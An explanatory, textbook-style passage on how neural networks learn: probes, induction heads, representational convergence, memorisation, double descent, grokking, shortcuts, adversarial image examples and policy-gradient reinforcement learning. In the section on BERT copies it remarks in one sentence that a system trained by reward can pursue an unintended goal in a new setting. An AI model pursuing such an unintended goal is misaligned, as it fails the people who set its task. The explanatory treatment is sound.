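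Those probes were themselves small nonlinear networks, and linear probes were wrong on about a fifth of the squares. The probes had been trained to detect whether each disc was black or white, but Neel Nanda and others later found that the model encoded whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on these labels were about 99% accurate in the later layers. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so with this encoding it doesn't need separate rules for black and white.

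### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

A transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces Ana Quill, and the word "Ana" appears again later. An induction head can predict that "Quill" comes next, even if the model never saw the name in training.

The circuit needs heads in two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Quill" also encodes "preceded by Ana". When "Ana" appears again, the induction head in the later layer gives most of its attention to the vector that encodes "preceded by Ana". It then copies that vector's token, which raises the probability of "Quill".

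In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked how these heads developed in 34 transformers. They measured each model's use of earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed near −0.4 nats in small and large models. That corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early in it. The induction heads formed during the same short period. Models with only one layer did not show this change.

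The linear network suggests a reason for the abruptness. The later head uses information that the earlier head supplies, so neither is of much use until the other has begun to form. The slope for each is therefore small at first, as it is for two small weights that multiply each other. This is only an analogy. Researchers have worked out in more detail why a small network trained on modular addition also changes suddenly.

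Olsson and colleagues had good evidence of cause and effect in small models. Removing the induction heads from a trained model greatly reduced its use of earlier text. When they changed the architecture so that an induction head needed only one layer, one-layer models formed them too. For large models, their evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as the models got better at using earlier text.

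Researchers call this use of the prompt in-context learning. A model given three examples of a made-up code may decipher a fourth. The examples change only the model's activations. Its weights, including the circuit that pretraining built into them, stay the same. Copying repeated text is only a simple case of in-context learning, so induction heads may not explain all of it.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

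Two networks with different random starts have different weights, and comparing their units one by one usually makes little sense. But researchers can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For every input, they find its k nearest neighbours in each network's representation, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k

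A score of 1 means identical neighbours everywhere.

Huh and colleagues used this measure to argue that networks are converging. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was 0.16 with k = 10, which means that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours were shared, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

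*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that models are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. It calls this the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), senior author Phillip Isola explained that language and vision match "because they're both shadows of the same world". The paper suggests three pressures towards convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

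There is also a mathematical argument, for networks trained to distinguish things that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity between two items a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If bicycles and helmets appear together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is ln 4, or 1.39. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, this number would be the same for pictures and for text, so both networks would arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data breaks this condition. A picture cannot convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and a caption leaves out most of a picture.

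### What the 2026 studies found

Two statistical effects inflated some of the earlier evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that wide representations can look similar by chance when there are few examples. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores can be quite high. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

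For measures that use all the pairwise similarities, the trend largely disappeared. With linear CKA, a popular measure of this kind, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The conclusion was that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the original mathematical argument implies the distances should match too, so the remaining evidence supports only a weaker claim.

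*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers linked all the examples into one network with the smallest possible total distance, then counted how many links two models shared. This overlap also generally increased with model size after the correction for chance. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

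The size of the image collection matters even more. Among only 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have few other vehicles to be near, so its nearest neighbours are the same in both models. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle in a vision model, but captions about the same make in a language model. Scores comparing two vision models or two language models stayed stable.

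The score across pictures and text also stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Better language models and richer captions did not eliminate this difference. The convergence is therefore real but coarse. Gröger and colleagues' "local" agreement is also coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection.

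Even if two networks' representations agreed perfectly, that would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a pattern of activations appears for cows and also for horses seen in the dark, it might represent "cow" and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "cow or horse in the dark". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across text and images, but argues that the world's underlying statistics are not a representation for models to converge on.

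### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that better performance means better representations. They suspect that ordinary training often leaves representations fractured, with several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept. They also expect representations to be entangled, so that things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour in a generated image might also change the trees in the background.

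The main experiment compares two small networks that draw identical-looking pictures of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that drew them. The second has the same architecture, but the researchers started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's finished picture.

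The input is only a position, so the researchers could draw each hidden unit's activation as an image. Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network and later units built on it, whereas the two halves of the trained network's image became symmetrical only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, one opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. Changing a weight in the trained network distorted the skull without producing a meaningful change of this kind.

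Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network had tidy features along directions that do not line up with its units. The disorder remained when they looked at other directions and when they changed many weights at once in random combinations. It also remained in a network that used only ReLUs.

A more serious objection is that one skull is very little data. A network that draws a single picture gains nothing from using the same mechanism for both halves, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic in millions of contexts and has to generalise. The two skulls also differ in more than the training algorithm. Picbreeder's visitors had found a symmetrical shape long before anyone found a skull, and later pictures inherited it. When other researchers used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a given picture, it also produced bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues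 therefore blame the use of a fixed target more than gradient descent itself.

For language models, the evidence is suggestive. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have one general mechanism for counting, or enough separate mechanisms to cover both cases, and correct answers cannot distinguish the two. The Othello model is an example of how many narrow rules can produce accurate results. According to the analyses that Kumar and colleagues cite, it uses a large collection of such rules to update its accurate picture of the board, including one for a move to A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied.

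The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Huh and colleagues compare how networks arrange inputs, while Kumar and colleagues examine the mechanisms that produce the outputs. Two networks can place the same pictures near each other and still compute those positions in different ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured networks as equivalent to tidy ones when observed, but different when someone changes part of the system.

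The disagreement is about scale. Huh and colleagues expect larger models and more varied data to favour simple, shared solutions. Kumar and colleagues accept that scale could merge the fragments, but think it might instead add more until they cover every common case. They suggest, for example, training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it ever starts to use one mechanism for both halves of a skull.

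## Memorising and generalising

The same network can both memorise and generalise. Memorising means storing information about particular training examples, such as the label of one photograph. Generalising means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A network that has learned a separate rule for every common case can answer them all correctly and still fail on a new one.

### New cases and new kinds of case

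Developers usually measure generalisation by holding back part of the data as a test set. Lavie and colleagues define generalisation as accurate prediction on new data from the same distribution, which means the same source with the same chance of producing each example. The true error is then a probability:

true error = P(f(x; θ) ≠ y)

Here x is a random new input and y is its correct answer. The error on the test set estimates this probability. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data.

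The digit network described earlier classified 97.0% of 10,000 test images correctly. The standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000), or 0.17 percentage points, so its accuracy on further digits from the same source is almost certainly between 96.5% and 97.5%. The calculation does not apply to digits from a different source, such as house numbers photographed from a moving car. Performance on such data is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and it can be much worse even when the change looks minor. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

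Most theories of generalisation concern new cases from the same distribution, which are hard enough to explain.

### Networks that fit random labels

Classical statistical learning theory starts from capacity, which is roughly how well a family of models can fit arbitrary labels. If a model from a low-capacity family fits plenty of data, it will probably do well on new data too, because such an inflexible family was unlikely to fit the data by luck. If a family can fit any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has found a real pattern.

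In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether successful image networks have low capacity in practice. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. The new labels had no relation to the photographs, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. The researchers kept the architecture and the optimiser's settings the same. The table shows three of the networks, trained without techniques to prevent overfitting.

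| Network | Weights | Random labels fitted | Test accuracy after random labels | Test accuracy after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |

The same networks that generalised from true labels could also memorise a whole training set with random labels, where guessing would score 10%. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks even fitted images made of random pixels.

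Memorising random labels takes little storage. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each weight in the Inception network. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough.

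Regularisation, the general name for techniques that discourage complicated solutions, does not explain why the networks generalise either. The Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the test set with weight decay and random cropping of the images, and 85.75% without them. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the random ones.

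According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiment shows that theories based only on the architecture are usually too weak, not that deep networks can't generalise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images, which can help them learn real labels afterwards. The training can also make this harder, because the later layers become too specialised.

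### Double descent

Classical theory also suggests that as models grow, test error should fall and then rise, in a U shape. Models that are too small miss real patterns (underfitting), while models that are too large also fit the noise (overfitting).

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that test error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again as the model grows, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent, although Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the first reports of it to at least 1989.

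Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a model is trained on one example whose target, y = 0.1, is pure noise, so the best prediction is always 0. With one input x and one weight w, the only perfect fit is w = y/x. If x is 0.01, w is 10, and the model predicts 10 for a new input of 1. With 100 inputs of typical size 1, infinitely many weight settings fit the example. The setting with the smallest weights spreads the noise over all 100 inputs, and a typical new prediction is off by only about 0.01.

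The same thing happens with more examples. Suppose there are n examples, p independent and normally distributed inputs, and noise of variance σ². If we use the smallest-weights solution whenever several fit, the noise adds this much squared error on average:

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1
σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

With 100 examples and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Inputs (p) | Added error |
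|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

This is only the part of the error that comes from noise. The model also has to capture the real pattern, and small weights help with that only if the inputs that matter are large. This was the case when Lavie and colleagues fit simple curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family in which a degree-10 component needs a weight about 4.6 times as large as a constant component of the same average size does. The smallest-weights solution therefore uses low degrees for the main shape and adds a little of the high degrees to fit the noise. The number of weights had to be just right when there were fewer weights than examples, but any large enough number worked well once there were more.

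*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) cites work showing that the double descent curve can have any number of peaks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, mention a critique that restores the ordinary U-shaped curve for several methods by measuring capacity differently, though it does not cover deep learning. Large language models often have fewer weights than training tokens, so double descent is at most part of the reason they generalise.

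### A preference for simple functions

When many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, the loss does not determine which one training finds. A popular proposal is that training tends to find settings that compute simpler functions.

Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial that has terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the order of the term:

loss = error on the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

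If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest fit is a straight line. If they are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high-order terms and fits the noise. It behaves like the image networks, and nobody finds it mysterious. Wilson argues on this basis that the puzzle is much smaller than people claim, and that theory from decades ago already covers it. One such result holds for all models h at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

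true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

P(h) is the share we assign to model h before seeing the data, and the shares of all models add up to at most 1. If we give a model that compresses to C bits a share of about 2^(−C), its penalty depends on its compressed size and not on its number of weights. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. A model that has memorised 50,000 random labels nearly always needs at least 166,000 bits. Its penalty is then at least 107 points, which guarantees nothing because error can't exceed 100%. The formula therefore separates the two cases that capacity could not. Wilson cites a refined version that guarantees, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

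However, a tight guarantee does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis examined the parts of the refined version separately. Compression causes the network to make many mistakes even on the training data, and these mistakes account for most of the bound. The part that measures complexity hardly changed with the number of training examples, or between an easy dataset and a hard one.

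Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more fundamental objection. Classical theory proves that limited families of models have small generalisation gaps, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts instead favour simple individual models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking that kind of simplicity to good predictions. Simplicity also depends on how a model is described. For example, the family sin(αx) has only one adjustable number but infinite capacity. The formula above is valid for any shares, including ones that favour complicated models. It gives a useful guarantee only if models that fit real data are among those we favoured, which is an assumption about the data.

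Wilson is right that a perfect fit to noisy data is not a paradox, since a polynomial can achieve one. But this does not explain why the functions that neural networks tend to learn suit photographs and text so well. Wilson also says that how networks learn features, and how one architecture can work on many kinds of data, are still poorly understood.

### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Large steps push gradient descent towards flat minima, which plausibly generalise better because they are easier to compress. A flat solution still works if its weights are slightly wrong, so we can write them down with fewer digits.

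In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a serious objection. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the curvature but not the outputs. In the two-weight network from earlier, the solutions (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) give the same output for every x, although their sharpness is 2 and about 16. They must generalise equally well, so raw sharpness cannot explain why some solutions generalise better than others.

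Researchers responded by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight. By that measure, both settings in the example have a sharpness of 2. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such adjusted measures on collections of image networks. It looked at pairs in which one network was both flatter and less complex than the other, and so should have the smaller generalisation gap.

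For one architecture, with the overall size of the weights as the measure of complexity, this prediction failed in 49.5% of pairs when sharpness meant the effect of tiny changes, but in only 3.4% when it meant the effect of larger ones. For another architecture, even the best combination of measures failed in 27.7% of pairs. These are correlations, so they don't show that flatness causes good generalisation. Such measures can also be unreliable. In Zhang and Louis's tests, the learning rate determined whether one popular complexity measure rose or fell as labels became noisier, although such changes barely affect how well a network performs.

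### The effect of the optimiser

When many solutions fit a linear model's training data, gradient descent determines which one is found. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of those inputs. Suppose the only training example has the input (2, 1) and the target 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, and gradient descent from zero arrives at (2, 1), the solution closest to zero. The weights (0, 5) fit equally well, but for the new input (0, 1) they predict 5, while the weights (2, 1) predict 1.

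It is much harder to establish which solutions gradient descent tends to find in a deep network, and there is evidence that networks can generalise without this bias. Wilson cites a 2021 experiment in which full-batch gradient descent did nearly as well as the mini-batch version, so the noise from mini-batches cannot be the main reason for success. In a 2022 experiment, researchers guessed weights at random until a set fit the training data, and the result generalised competitively. Wilson argues that solutions that generalise take up far more of the space of weights than solutions that don't, so almost any search will find one. However, guessing is practical only with very small datasets, because each further example makes a lucky fit less likely. The evidence for large networks is therefore indirect, and Wilson accepts that a good optimiser can still improve generalisation.

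### Structure in the data

None of these preferences can work for every possible task. Three binary digits can form eight inputs, and there are 256 ways to label those inputs 0 or 1. If a network has learned five of the labels, the other three can still take any of eight combinations. Averaged over those eight combinations, every learning method gets half of the remaining labels right. Real tasks must therefore be unusual in a way that suits neural networks. The random-label experiment is direct evidence for this, because changing only the labels cut the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 9.78%.

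Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the simplicity of the world explains very little about why networks succeed if our main evidence for that simplicity is that machine learning works. They suggest looking at how people collect and organise data, which may make simple patterns easier to find, but they admit that this explanation fits text copied from the internet less well. A full explanation would have to describe both the structure of real data and the functions that training reaches most easily. Simon and colleagues say that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise data distributions, and that no unified framework explains why networks perform as well as they do.

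### Grokking: addition modulo 113

Researchers have worked out in detail how a network goes from memorising to generalising on one small task. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers sometimes memorise their training data and then, much later, quite suddenly start to get new cases right. They called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which wraps round to 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Every training step used all the training questions. The network soon got all the training questions right but did badly on the test questions. After about 10,000 steps, its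 accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%.

The network had found a way to add using waves. It encodes each number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a position on a circle. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so going up by 113 brings the position back to where it started. To add a and b, the network combines their two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
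sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final layers then score each possible answer c using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 100 + 20 and c = 7, the angle is w × 113, a whole number of turns.

One wave is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. The network in the main experiment used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores for the right answer to 100 + 20 and for a wrong answer, 15:

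| k | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The first wave alone is barely enough to distinguish 7 from 15, but the five waves together separate them easily, because they all peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Replacing the scores with that sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

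### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow it during training. They computed the loss with only the five key frequencies left in to measure how well the waves work alone. They also computed the training loss with only those five removed to measure how much the network still depended on memorised answers.

For roughly the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised. Over the next 8,000 steps its test accuracy stayed low, but the waves steadily improved and the network relied on them more. Then the memorised part faded and the test accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised part had been adding noise to the answers for unseen questions, which drowned out the general algorithm until late in training.

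Weight decay drives this change. Once the network has memorised the training questions, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. This favours solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights. Using the same few waves to answer all 3,800 questions takes smaller weights than memorising each answer. In these experiments, grokking did not occur without regularisation.

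Weight decay also helps to explain the long delay. If the weights start out too large by a factor of α and shrink at a rate λ, they reach the right size after time (ln α)/λ. With α = 10 and λ = 0.001, that is about 2,300 time units. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the switch to a better solution takes a time of this order. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), small transformers either kept memorising or went on to generalise, and the learning rate at the boundary between these outcomes was inversely proportional to the weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as setting a threshold for whether the waves form.

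He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from in a simpler two-layer network. Several frequencies compete inside each hidden unit, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the two layers wins. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each unit learns. Each unit then gives a noisy answer, and the noise cancels across many units.

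Other aspects of grokking remain unsettled. Some researchers have reported it without explicit regularisation, and others with features that never change. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task. Simple one-layer networks used every available frequency, which would be 56 for this problem, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The setting is also artificial, since Nanda and colleagues repeated the same small dataset 40,000 times with strong weight decay, whereas a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times.

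### How much language models memorise

In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured the storage capacity of language models by training them on random strings, which contain no pattern to generalise from. Models stored more as the amount of data increased, until they were full. For models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had estimated that models can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight in a form they can use to answer questions.

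If the 3.6-bit figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. Such a model can't hold more than a tiny part of its training text word for word, so it must predict most text from patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual texts until they ran out of capacity. Models trained on still larger datasets stored less about each text and generalised more.

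In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, which is a lot of text because the dataset is enormous. Larger models memorised more, and passages were easier to extract if they occurred more often in the data or if the prompt was longer. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested whether open models could continue passages from books. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact next 50 tokens a probability of more than one half, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token. The model had memorised most of the other books far less.

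### Shortcuts

A network can do well on a test set without having learned what its designers intended. It may instead rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at another. Networks could recognise almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, so they could do well partly by identifying the hospital, even on a test set from the same hospitals. The pneumonia networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

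Networks can learn shortcuts even when the data was collected properly. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people called it a cat. Texture is a good clue in ordinary photographs, and a network can detect it from small patches without identifying the overall shape. So a preference for simple functions, which may explain why networks generalise at all, can also lead them to rely on the wrong feature.

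### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a network fail. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013. A simple way to make one uses backpropagation, but computes slopes for the input x instead of for the weights:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

This moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In a 2014 example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference. The network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the changed version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

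Tiny changes can have such a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every value by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.06. This is why networks can be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack. The same reasoning often works for deep networks because, although they are not linear, they are nearly linear for small changes to the input.

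Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that these failures are not simply a result of memorising. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph so that a network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the labels were now wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the class, even though people don't notice them. A network that uses such patterns generalises well to ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change the patterns without changing what a person sees.

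### The same score, different behaviour

In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. On a standard test set, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. On these, the copies scored between 0% and 66.2%.

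The usual test set had too few pairs of this kind to affect the score much, so a copy that mostly checked whether the two sentences shared the same words could do as well as one that also used word order. Training and test data constrain a network only on the kinds of input they contain. On other inputs, its behaviour depends on the architecture, the optimiser and sometimes, as here, chance. For the same reason, a system trained by reward can pursue an unintended goal in a new setting. A larger test set from the same source would have measured the 84% more precisely, but the researchers found the differences between the copies only by changing the kind of question.

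## Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a network using only scores for its attempts. This is useful because learning by prediction needs a right answer for every example, and for many tasks nobody can supply one, though an attempt may still be easy to score. In chess, for example, few people could name the best move in a difficult position, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won.

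*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated creature that has four neurons and three adjustable numbers. The program tries random changes to the numbers and shifts the numbers in the directions that bring the creature more light, much as evolution strategies do. After 2,000 tries, the creature finds the light and stays there. More common methods vary the network's actions instead of its weights, so backpropagation can compute how to change each weight.

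### Policies, episodes and returns

The network acts as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. An action is a single choice, such as a chess move, and an episode is one complete attempt, such as a whole game. The return is the total reward, or score, over the episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less.

For a language model, each token is an action and each answer is an episode. The model usually receives a single reward at the end, so the return equals the reward.

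### The policy gradient

Suppose a program checks an answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The checker has no useful slopes, so backpropagation cannot pass through it. Backpropagation cannot pass through the random choice of tokens either. But the probability the network gave the chosen tokens is a smooth function of the weights.

Let π(y) be the probability of answer y and R(y) its reward. Training should raise the expected reward:

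J(θ) = Σ π(y)R(y)

The sum covers every possible answer. R(y) does not depend on the weights, so the gradient is Σ R(y)∇π(y). Nobody could compute this sum directly, because there are far too many answers. However, the slope of ln π is the slope of π divided by π, so we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y)∇ln π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y)R(y)∇ln π(y)

The policy gradient is an average over answers sampled from the policy, so a modest number of samples gives an estimate of it.

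The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Each term is the negative of that token's cross-entropy loss. Training therefore computes the same step as if the model's own answer were the right text, then multiplies that step by the reward. In a game, the product also includes the probabilities of the opponent's replies. These do not depend on the network's weights, so they drop out of the gradient, and the method needs no equations for the opponent.

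We can check the formula on a choice between two actions. The right one has a reward of 1 and a probability p of 0.2, and the wrong one has a reward of 0. Raising the right action's softmax score raises ln p at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.8. The policy picks that action a fifth of the time, so the formula gives an average slope of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The expected reward is p, and its slope, p(1 − p), is also 0.16.

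### Baselines

The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose two actions are equally likely and earn rewards of 11 and 10. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the better action's score is 0.5 when the policy picks that action and −0.5 when it picks the other. Multiplying each slope by the reward earned gives 5.5 and −5. Their average, 0.25, is correct, but each sample is far from it.

Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards leaves 0.5 and −0.5, and both samples then give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.25. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. It is positive for actions that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse.

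### PPO and the penalty for drifting

Sampling answers is expensive, so developers often take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, limits how far those extra steps can go. It maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage, r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage stops gaining once it reaches 0.36. One with a negative advantage stops losing at 0.24. The minimum matters when a good action has become less likely by accident, because the slope then stays in place and can correct the mistake. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, which learns to predict the return.

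Many recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates this drift from each sampled answer as

q − ln q − 1, where q = π_ref(y)/π(y)

The penalty is zero if the new model and the reference give the answer the same probability, 0.19 if the new model gives it twice the reference's probability, and 1.40 if it gives ten times. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift more than it limited the total drift.

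### Eight answers to one question

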